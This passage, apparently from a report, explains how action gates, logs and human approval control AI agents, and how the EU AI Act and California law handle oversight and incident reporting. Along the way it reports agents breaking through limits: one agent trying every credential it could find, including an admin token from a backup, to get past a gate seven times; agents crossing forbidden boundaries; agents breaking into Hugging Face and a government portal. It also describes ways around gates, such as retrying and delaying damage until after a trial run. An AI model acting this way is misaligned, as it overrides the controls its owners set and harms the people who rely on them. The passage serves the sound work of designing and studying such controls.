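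4. Check policy and earlier steps: the shop's rules require the owner's approval and a backup less than an hour old before anyone deletes production data. The gate finds no approval, and the last backup is twelve hours old.
5. Decide: the gate can allow the action, refuse it, limit it (for instance to test databases) or hold it for a person. Here it holds the deletion and asks the database's owner.
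6. Record: the gate stores the proposal, the facts it checked, the rule it applied and the decision.

The shop could instead have relied on a log with an alert. The times below are invented but realistic.

| Time | Log and alert only | Action gate |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent sends the command | The agent sends the command, and the gate holds it |
| 14:00:02 | The database is gone | The database is still running |
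| 14:01 | An alert goes out | The owner receives a request for approval |
| 14:10 | The owner reads the alert and starts restoring the backup | The owner refuses, and the agent deletes old log files instead |
| 16:10 | The shop reopens without twelve hours of orders | The shop has stayed open |

Both arrangements record the command accurately, but the two seconds available are far too short for anyone to respond to an alert. If the owner had wanted the database deleted, the gate would have delayed the deletion by ten minutes.

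Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, give a strict version of the decision:

allow = at least one permission applies, and every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies, and every check runs without error

The gate follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults by refusing an action when a required fact is missing. The agent cannot pass the gate by claiming that the owner approved. The approval must come from a source the agent does not control, and it allows one exact action to run once.

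An instruction to the agent is much weaker than a gate, because nothing stops an agent that ignores it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, found that agents crossed a forbidden boundary in 4 of 60 runs when they had a neutral rules file and no gate. In another run, a gate blocked an agent seven times as it tried to purge a calendar. The agent had tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file.

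### Harm spread over several steps

Suppose an agent reads confidential customer records and later emails a report to someone outside the company. It may be allowed to do each of these things, but doing both could leak the records. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore argue that a gate should judge the path an agent has taken as well as its next action. They write each rule as a function:

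risk of breaking the rule = f(agent, steps so far, proposed action, shared state)

The shared state covers what other agents have done. A bank may need it to stop an agent advising on a takeover from passing information to one trading the shares. Ordinary permissions depend only on the agent's identity and the type of action, so they can't express such rules.

A spending limit can have the same weakness. If purchases above €5,000 need approval, an agent can make two purchases of €4,900 without approval unless the gate keeps a running total. Citigroup's trading system had a similar gap because it limited each order but not the whole basket.

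Kaptein and colleagues combine the risks from separate rules into one score:

total risk = 1 − (1 − risk 1) × (1 − risk 2) × …

The total risk score is the chance that an action breaks at least one rule, if the risks are independent. Ten rules that each give a risk of 10% produce a total of about 65%, so a gate may block an action that no single rule would have blocked. The total means little unless the scores are real probabilities. In the example system, made by a company called Kyvvu, they are only severity ratings. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, and their paper reports no experiments.

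A firm can apply the same rules to a log after the agent has acted, but then they can only flag violations. This may be all it can do if it rents the agent from a supplier that shares the logs but offers no way to intercept the agent's actions.

Even a gate that takes earlier actions into account covers only the actions that reach it. An agent that can write and run code might contact a database directly or start another program that the gate doesn't monitor. Withholding the database password prevents direct access unless the agent finds a copy elsewhere, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

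### Commands that look harmless

The shop's agent could also destroy the database with a command that doesn't contain the word "delete". Developers often start a routine database update by typing "make migrate", which runs whatever instructions a project file contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which those instructions also deleted three tables. A commercial gate that checked the command's text but not its effects allowed the command.

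Wu and colleagues built a gate called Caper that tries each command out first:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no internet connection.
2. It runs the command there and keeps the output from the agent.
3. It sends a short report of the effects to a separate AI model.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

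In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update the user needed.

To measure false blocks, Wu and colleagues paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a safe version that had the same request and command but ran harmless code. The approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe versions when given only the conversation and the command, and 1.0% when also given the report of effects. The report also reduced harm, from 17.6% of the dangerous tasks to 7.8%, whereas a stricter gate usually reduces harm but increases false blocks.

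The experiment also included YoloFS, a system that shows the agent what its command changed and lets it undo the damage. Harm still occurred in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 runs, and 33 of the 36 runs where it undid nothing ended in harm. Timing only partly explains this result, because YoloFS relied on the agent that had made the mistake, whereas Caper used an independent judge. But timing clearly matters for leaks. In another set of tests, which included stolen credentials, YoloFS did slightly worse than no approval system (21.2% of tasks harmed against 19.7%), and Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it.

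Caper has the same problem with anything that leaves its workspace, so it works offline. A malicious program might also detect the trial run and delay its damage until afterwards. The tests did not include an attacker who adapted in this way.

### Which rules suit a gate

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers six tests for deciding whether a rule belongs in a gate. Its main example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. A gate is well suited to checking that a supplier is on an approved list and to requiring approval above a spending limit, but not to keeping the ranking of suppliers fair. The table applies the tests to the fair-ranking rule and to the online shop's rule about its database.

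| Test | Deleting production data needs approval | Supplier ranking must be fair |
|---|---|---|
| When must someone act? | Before the deletion | Often after a pattern appears |
| Can the gate see what it needs? | Yes, the command and the approval | Only partly |
| Is the rule clear-cut? | Yes | No, people disagree about what is fair |
| How much judgment does it take? | Little | A lot |
| Can someone correct a mistake later? | Often not fully | Usually, by changing the ranking |
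| Will the evidence be clear? | Yes | Often not |

Koch's tests are rules of thumb, and the paper does not try them out on working systems. The tests draw on older work about which security policies software can enforce.

The best-known result is in Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which considers a monitor that watches a program run, has information only about what has happened so far, and can only halt the program. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing later can make up for it. It could enforce "Never email customer records to an outsider" but not "Answer every customer eventually", because however long a customer has waited, the answer might still come.

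Formally, let σ be a whole run of the program, which may be endless, and let σ[1…i] be its first i steps. Let τ be any run so far, and let P(σ) mean that σ obeys the policy. The policy has to judge each run on its own, and it must meet two conditions:

if not P(τ), then not P(τρ) for every continuation ρ

if not P(σ), then not P(σ[1…i]) for some finite i

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. If a later step could repair a violation, halting the program would stop a run that might have turned out acceptable. If a violation never showed up in any finite part of the run, the monitor would have no point at which to halt the program.

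The result does not guarantee that a gate can enforce every safety property, because the gate also needs access to the relevant facts and the ability to stop the action. But a gate can block harmful sequences like the leaked report. "No outside email after reading confidential records" is a safety property, so a gate that records the earlier steps can enforce it.

A gate can enforce more rules if it can take actions as well as halt the agent. For example, it could send a customer an overdue reply. But it would still have trouble enforcing rules that depend on comparing many decisions.

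### Why fairness is hard to enforce one decision at a time

An agent that decides on small loans might approve 40 of 100 applicants from one town and 30 of 100 from another. The difference may be unfair, but no single refusal makes it so, and each refused applicant may have had too little income. The agent could also close the gap later by approving 30 of the next 50 applicants from the second town, which would raise that town's rate to 40%. A rule about long-run approval rates therefore fails Schneider's conditions, because no finite record is enough to determine whether the agent has broken it.

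The lender could turn fairness into a safety property by requiring that the two towns' approval rates never differ by more than five percentage points. But if the agent approves the first applicant from one town and refuses the first from the other, the gap is already 100 points. Applying the limit only after 1,000 decisions would avoid that problem. Even then, if an approval would push the gap over the limit, the gate could only block it, which would keep the rates close by turning away a qualified applicant.

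Another idea of fairness is that an applicant should get the same answer whichever town they live in. Checking this requires comparing two runs of the agent, but in real use only one of them happens. Testers can make the comparison before launch by submitting applications that differ only in address.

For the supplier ranking, Koch recommends careful design, regular audits and human review of exceptions. The audits are detective controls and depend on a log of every decision, including refusals. The auditor also needs the power to suspend the agent, a power Australia's Ombudsman lacked over Robodebt.

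### Harm stopped and work blocked

Most published tests of gates use attacks or mistakes that researchers arranged in advance. Sankar and colleagues tested their gate on five fairly small Qwen models, first in simulated customer service and then against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Aegis, a gate that scans each tool call for signs of risk.

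Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, has a gate called auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results on its own employees' work. Ji and colleagues (2026) tried auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as clearing out old files without saying exactly which, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

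| Gate and test | Harm | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues, customer service | At least 33 forbidden actions without the gate, none with it | Tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues, direct prompt injection | Successful attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9% | Tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5% |
| Caper, harm hidden in tools | Tasks harmed fell from 71.6% to 7.8% | Blocked 1.0% of safe twins |
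| Aegis, selected attacks | Blocked all 48 | Blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless actions |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's staff | Missed 17% of 52 overeager actions | Blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | Missed 81.0% of 142 risky actions | Blocked 19.8% of 111 safe actions |

The small fall in completed customer service tasks could be due to chance. In that test, agents received the reason for each refusal and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. When agents learned only that the action had not run, they completed 68.9% of tasks and repeated blocked calls more often. Explaining refusals therefore seems to be an easy way to reduce the harm from false blocks.

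The policy caused the much larger fall in task completion in the prompt injection test. Sankar and colleagues let the agents read data but not change it, so the gate blocked legitimate changes along with malicious ones. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely involved changes, completion stayed at about 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

Sankar and colleagues also used a computer to prove that the gate applies its rules exactly as written, but this doesn't show that the rules are sensible. Australia's employment department had a similar problem when it tested its software against business rules that no longer matched the law. A gate on tools also can't prevent harm from what the agent tells people, such as bad medical advice.

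The two results for auto mode are far apart, partly because Ji and colleagues chose requests that were hard to judge. Another reason is that auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, since developers can normally undo such edits. The published percentages imply that 51 of the 142 risky actions never reached the AI reviewer. The reviewer missed 64 of the 91 that did. Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since then, so the current version may do better.

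Fixed rules may cause fewer false blocks than an AI model's judgment. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a gate with fixed rules blocked no legitimate actions, while two gates that used an AI model blocked 4.3% and 8.2% of them. But the fixed rules blocked only three actions in total, so they may simply have covered less.

An agent can also keep trying after a check blocks it. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a gate that intervened on 94.8% of actions that broke policy. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting through, an agent that tried seven times, like the one with the calendar, would succeed at least once about 31% of the time. Auto mode limits repeated attempts by turning to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

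### How much time a check adds

The delay depends mostly on whether the gate has to call an AI model. Aegis runs its checks in ordinary software and adds 8.3 milliseconds to a typical action. In the core of Tallam's design, each decision takes microseconds, though Tallam has not yet tested the full system with a working agent.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a gate that uses an AI model to choose whether to execute an action, refuse it or ask a person. The gate adds 1.57 seconds to each step, on top of the 3.75 seconds the agent needs. Over 200 steps, it would add more than five minutes, whereas Aegis would add less than two seconds. Caper's approval takes about 3.2 seconds.

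The choice of defence can affect how long a task takes more than the decision to have one. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) timed several defences on the same four groups of tasks. With Progent, the average task took between 5.7 and 11.9 seconds, depending on the group. With Drift, it took six to eight times as long.

A check that adds five minutes to a long task matters little if the agent is working overnight. The delay would matter more to a customer waiting for an answer, and a firm could then use the slow check only for actions that are hard to undo.

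### People who approve almost everything

A gate can hold an action for a person to review, but that person may not review it carefully. Anthropic reported early in 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with doctors who override drug warnings, the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably for safe commands.

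In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Testers refused six commands that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that auto mode stopped alone, a gain that hardly justifies interrupting a person throughout the day.

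Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own data is at stake. The comparison is also weak evidence about a specialist who reviews one important action a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to production systems.

People seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Frequent requests also encourage people to switch the gate off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are among the most powerful an agent can run.

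Asking a person to approve only irreversible actions would mean far fewer interruptions than asking about every action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an AI model classified 0.8% of about a million actions by customers' agents as irreversible. The estimate is rough, because the model was given each action in isolation and some of the actions may have been simulated. The model also classified 73% of actions as having some human involvement, but that could include someone who approves every request without reading it.

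Experienced users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They have partly replaced a preventive control with a detective one. This can work well for code that a developer can restore, but it would be too late to protect the shop's database.

### What a record needs to be evidence

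If the owner of the shop's database had approved the deletion and later denied it, the shop would need a record that could settle the matter. Nian and colleagues list five things such a record must establish:

- What happened: the exact command and its result, as well as the fact that the agent used the database tool.
- The context: earlier attempts, refusals, retries and approvals. A deletion on the first try looks different from one that followed three refusals.
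- Whether the action broke a rule: every fact that the rule depends on.
- Who was responsible: the whole chain from the engineer to the agent and any other agent it used.
- Whether the record is genuine: some protection against later changes.

Checking a rule against a record has three possible results: obeyed, broken or undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that the result is always undecidable if a fact the rule requires is missing from every relevant entry. If the shop's log has the time, the agent and the command but no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the owner approved the deletion, however many entries it has.

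Each log entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks its link to the next and makes the tampering visible. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so a stronger system also signs the entries with a secret key. Aegis does both, but the shop would have to keep the key away from the agent.

A gate can easily create this kind of record because it has to collect most of the facts before it can decide. It may still miss some. For example, Aegis records which agent made a request but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

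An auditor should also be able to repeat the gate's decision. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want rules that always give the same answer for the same facts, and a log that records which version of the rules applied. An AI reviewer may answer differently the second time, so its original answer and reasons need to be logged too. A log this detailed contains sensitive data, so the shop has to restrict who can read it.

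### When to log first

A firm that is new to using an agent may not know which rules it needs. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in a trial mode, in which the gate logs the actions it would have blocked but lets them through. People can then check the logged actions and loosen the rule if it flags too many legitimate ones.

The trial has to be long enough to reveal rare false blocks. If a rule flags none of 300 legitimate actions, its true rate of false blocks could still be as high as about 1%, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of actions tested. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 legitimate actions a day would have about ten of them blocked. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 legitimate actions with none flagged.

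Logging may also be enough for actions that people can easily undo. This was Anthropic's reason for letting auto mode skip checks on edits to project files. But Machine Heart reports that many of the risky changes in Ji and colleagues' test were edits of this kind. A developer can restore a settings file in seconds, but may not be able to undo what other programs did after reading it. A firm should therefore treat an action as reversible only if its effects can be undone.

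The online shop could log the agent's routine work for a month while it drafts rules, but block unapproved deletions of production data from the first day, because that rule is already clear and a single mistake can do serious damage. If it also kept deleted data recoverable for a week, where the agent couldn't reach it, a log that someone reads every day would be enough for most deletions.

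## What the EU AI Act requires before and after harm

An online shop can decide which of its agent's actions to block and which only to log. A lender that uses AI to judge loan applicants in the European Union will have less choice once the main part of the AI Act applies in December 2027. The heaviest duties in the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), concern "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems for certain sensitive uses such as policing and recruitment. Credit scoring is also one of these uses, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

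The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

| When it acts | Duty | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Stay away from banned kinds of AI (Article 5) | Provider and deployer |
| Before use, with later updates | Find and reduce risks (Article 9) | Provider |
| Before use | Check that the system meets the Act's requirements (Article 43) | Provider, sometimes with an outside assessor |
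| During use | Let people oversee and stop the system (Article 14) | Provider designs it, deployer assigns the people |
| During use | Monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a risk (Article 26) | Deployer |
| After each event | Record it automatically (Article 12) | Provider builds this in |
| After each event | Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Whoever controls them |
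| After launch | Collect and analyse data on performance (Article 72) | Provider |
| After serious harm | Report it to the authorities (Article 73) | Provider |

### Checks before anyone uses the system

Article 5 bans practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act comes closest to requiring an automatic block in a recent addition to Article 5. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Since 2 December, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly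 produce such material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse. The Omnibus gives refusal training and output filters as examples of safeguards. A provider could not comply just by logging the images and reviewing them later.

For high-risk systems, Article 9 sets an order of preference much like the GAO's. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the remaining risks, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before launch against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. A provider might well conclude that its system needs a hard block, but Article 9 doesn't specify which risks require one.

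The conformity assessment in Article 43 checks whether the system meets the requirements. The provider then declares that it complies, attaches the CE mark used on European products and registers the system in an EU database (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). An outside body assesses some systems, but the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own. Knight Capital's staff also assessed the firm's own controls and concluded that the controls complied with the Market Access Rule.

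### What the log must contain, and who must read it

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which reproduces the text, the logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have changed substantially in a way its provider did not foresee
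- helping the provider monitor the system after launch
- helping the deployer monitor it in use

The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Its logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a credit-scoring system has to work out what is relevant to log. If the log omits a fact that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the system broke that rule, as Nian and colleagues proved for AI agents.

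Article 12 doesn't require anyone to read the log, or require the system to do anything when it records a problem. Any duty to read it has to come from the monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72, neither of which specifies how often to look or how quickly to respond.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for harms that emerge slowly. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and its victims needed old records to challenge their debts. But the Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a lender may have to keep logs longer, and other laws may also require this.

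### A stop button that someone has to press

Article 14 is about human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot unexpected behaviour
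- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A stop button would have helped at Knight Capital, whose risk monitor could not stop orders. But it only works if someone presses it. Uber's operator in Tempe had a brake pedal, but she was looking at her phone.

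Article 14 requires a manual preventive control for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 requires an automatic block, while the American Market Access Rule requires one for stock orders. The difference is partly due to scope. A rule for orders that exceed a limit is fairly easy to write, but the AI Act has to cover exam marking, border control and medical devices, and no single block would make sense for all of them.

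### When a deployer must suspend, and a provider must report

Article 26 contains the strongest duty during use. If a deployer has reason to consider that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the authority "without undue delay" and suspend its use of the system. But according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, banks and some other financial firms count as having met the monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules in financial law.

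Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring the system after launch. Spain's AI regulator has published a guide to this, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* summarises. The guide describes software that turns data from the system into indicators and raises automated alerts when they change. These suggestions go further than the Act, which doesn't mention alerts.

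Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The reporting deadlines, listed on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

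| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider must report sooner if it has established a likely link between the system and the harm. It can send an incomplete report first, which would have addressed OpenAI's reason for waiting to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule protects evidence, but it should not delay a suspension, because a system can be switched off without being altered.

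The Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that an indirect link between the system and the harm would be enough to require a report. That standard is broad, but *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes a single system and a single event. Its example is fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany that reacted to each other until prices rose, without explicit coordination. In such a case, each provider's log could look normal, and perhaps no provider would see an incident to report.

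### Three hundred wrong rejections an hour

A hypothetical online lender receives 1,000 loan applications an hour, day and night, and its credit-scoring system normally rejects 400 of them. At midnight, a faulty update makes the system treat any past part-time work as a sign of unstable income. The system then wrongly rejects another 300 applicants an hour, most of them women.

Suppose the lender checks its rejection rate once a day, its analyst needs a second day to find the cause, and switching to manual decisions takes four more hours. The last two rows show what could happen if the lender told the provider straight away but kept using the system.

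| Time since the update | What happens | People wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | The system logs the first wrong rejection | 1 |
| 24 hours | The analyst sees that rejections have jumped | 7,200 |
| 48 hours | The analyst finds the cause | 14,400 |
| 52 hours | The lender suspends the system | 15,600 |
| 17 days | The provider's deadline for a report expires | 122,400 |
| 24 days | The authority's deadline for taking measures expires | 172,800 |

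Logging comes first, but it doesn't require anyone to act on the fault. The first duty that does is the lender's duty to suspend the system and inform the provider and the authority. It applies after 48 hours at the latest, when the fault has already affected 14,400 people. It may apply after 24 hours, since the lender needs only a reason to think that the system may present a risk. For each day the lender remains unsure, the fault affects another 7,200 people. If the lender checked only weekly, which the Act doesn't rule out, the number could reach 50,400 before anyone noticed.

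An automatic control could act much sooner. In 15 minutes the system normally rejects about 100 of 250 applicants, and with the fault it rejects about 175. If the software held all further rejections for review whenever the count passed 140 in a 15-minute period, it would stop the wrong rejections within the first period, after no more than 75 of them. Random variation would almost never push the count past 140. An advertisement that attracted weaker applicants might, but the unnecessary hold would only delay some decisions. The provider could add this control under Article 9, and its risk assessment arguably should lead it to do so, but the Act does not mention this control.

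The example also depends on the fault affecting mainly women, which makes it probable discrimination. In financial services, only incidents involving fundamental rights have to be reported under the AI Act, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. If the update had rejected 300 people an hour at random, the provider might not have to report anything, and it is doubtful whether the lender would have to suspend the system.

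The log is most useful for the repair. If it includes each applicant's work history and its effect on the score, the lender can find all 15,600 people and reconsider their applications. By then, some will have lost a home or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

### Later dates and missing standards

Most of the high-risk rules, including Articles 9, 12, 14, 19 and 26, were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

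The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 43, 72 and 73, so they formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define those systems, so the three articles will probably have little effect before December 2027.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a credit-scoring system already on the market on 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to launch early and change little. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so an agency running something like Robodebt could not rely on the exemption after that.

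Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In May 2026, Data Protection Report found public drafts of three standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Most of the others were still in preparation. The first standard to gain official recognition covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2 December 2026). Providers still have no recognised standard for logging or human oversight, the two subjects on which the Act leaves most of the detail open. Legal 500 warns that the new dates are fixed, even if standards are late again.

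### Regulating in advance or suing afterwards

A government could instead let firms run their systems as they like and make them pay for any harm. This kind of liability works through deterrence. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four conditions that determine whether liability works better than regulation.

If firms understand the dangers and the cost of avoiding them better than a regulator does, liability has an advantage over regulation because it lets firms choose their own precautions. The regulator, knowing less, may require too much precaution or too little.

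Liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay. A company with €1 million has no more to lose from causing €100 million of harm than from causing €1 million, but regulation can still require it to take precautions against the larger harm.

Liability is weaker when a firm might escape a lawsuit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may each have lost too little to sue. The evidence may have disappeared by the time they find out.

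Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts are needed only when harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to check careful firms along with careless ones.

Liability tends to have the advantage in knowledge of the risks and in running costs. Regulation has the advantage when the party that causes harm could not pay for it or might escape suit. Shavell concluded that society should generally use both.

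Automated decisions seem especially prone to the problem of escape. A rejected loan applicant sees a refusal and has no way of knowing that an update caused it. Suppose that each of the 15,600 applicants loses €200 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, and that 2% of them successfully claim this back:

total harm = 15,600 × €200 = €3.12 million

amount the lender pays = €3.12 million × 2% = €62,400

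A €500,000 safeguard that would certainly prevent the fault is worth buying for society, but not for a lender that considers only its legal bill. However, if the lender would have earned €100 from each of those loans, it loses €1.56 million in profit, so it should buy the safeguard if it foresees the fault. When an error brings in money, an organisation has a financial reason not to prevent it. Robodebt's false debts, for example, were income for the government until somebody successfully challenged them.

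The AI Act makes it somewhat harder for firms to escape liability. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system for a sensitive use helps make decisions about them, and logs can provide evidence for a claim. But in 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Class actions can also help by combining many small claims into one large one, as they did in Australia.

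Inability to pay is mainly a problem with small firms, because a small firm that sells an AI agent to thousands of businesses could easily cause more harm than it can pay for.

Shavell's case for liability is stronger on knowledge, since no regulator could have told Knight to remove Power Peg. But a firm's better access to its code helps little if it doesn't look, and regulators have the advantage of seeing failures at many firms.

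### When the advance rule is wrong

A fixed rule can be wrong from the start, or become wrong as the technology changes. Citigroup's price threshold was sensible in March 2020 but too loose two years later. The firm could change that single number at any time, whereas a law takes longer to correct. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and the Act sorts systems largely by their intended purpose. The intended purpose of an agent set to research medicine spending gave no reason to expect that it might break into a government portal. The Omnibus now mentions "Agentic AI", but only as an emerging technology in a list of codes for assessment bodies.

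Advance rules also cost money when nothing goes wrong. The Omnibus itself acknowledges that the compliance burden turned out heavier than expected.

The drafters tried to keep the rules from becoming outdated by setting goals, such as effective oversight, and leaving the details to standards and providers. The rules can therefore adapt, but a provider may not learn that its oversight was inadequate until an authority investigates the harm, which weakens the advantage of regulating in advance. The Market Access Rule is a reasonable compromise for trading. It fixes the requirement to block orders, which is unlikely to become outdated, but lets the broker choose the limit because a fixed one likely would. A similar rule for automated decisions might require an automatic pause when results move far outside their normal range, and let the provider define that range. The pause would catch sudden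 faults like the lender's but miss a system that had been unfair since its launch.

### California's reporting law

California relies more on reports. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish their safety plans, but nobody has to approve a model before its release.

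The law defines such incidents narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Medicare breach would probably not qualify, because it injured no one and the government considered its direct effects minor.

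The AI Act separately requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, a duty that the draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Even an immediate report of the break-in would have come too late to prevent the copying, which was over before OpenAI discovered its agents' role.
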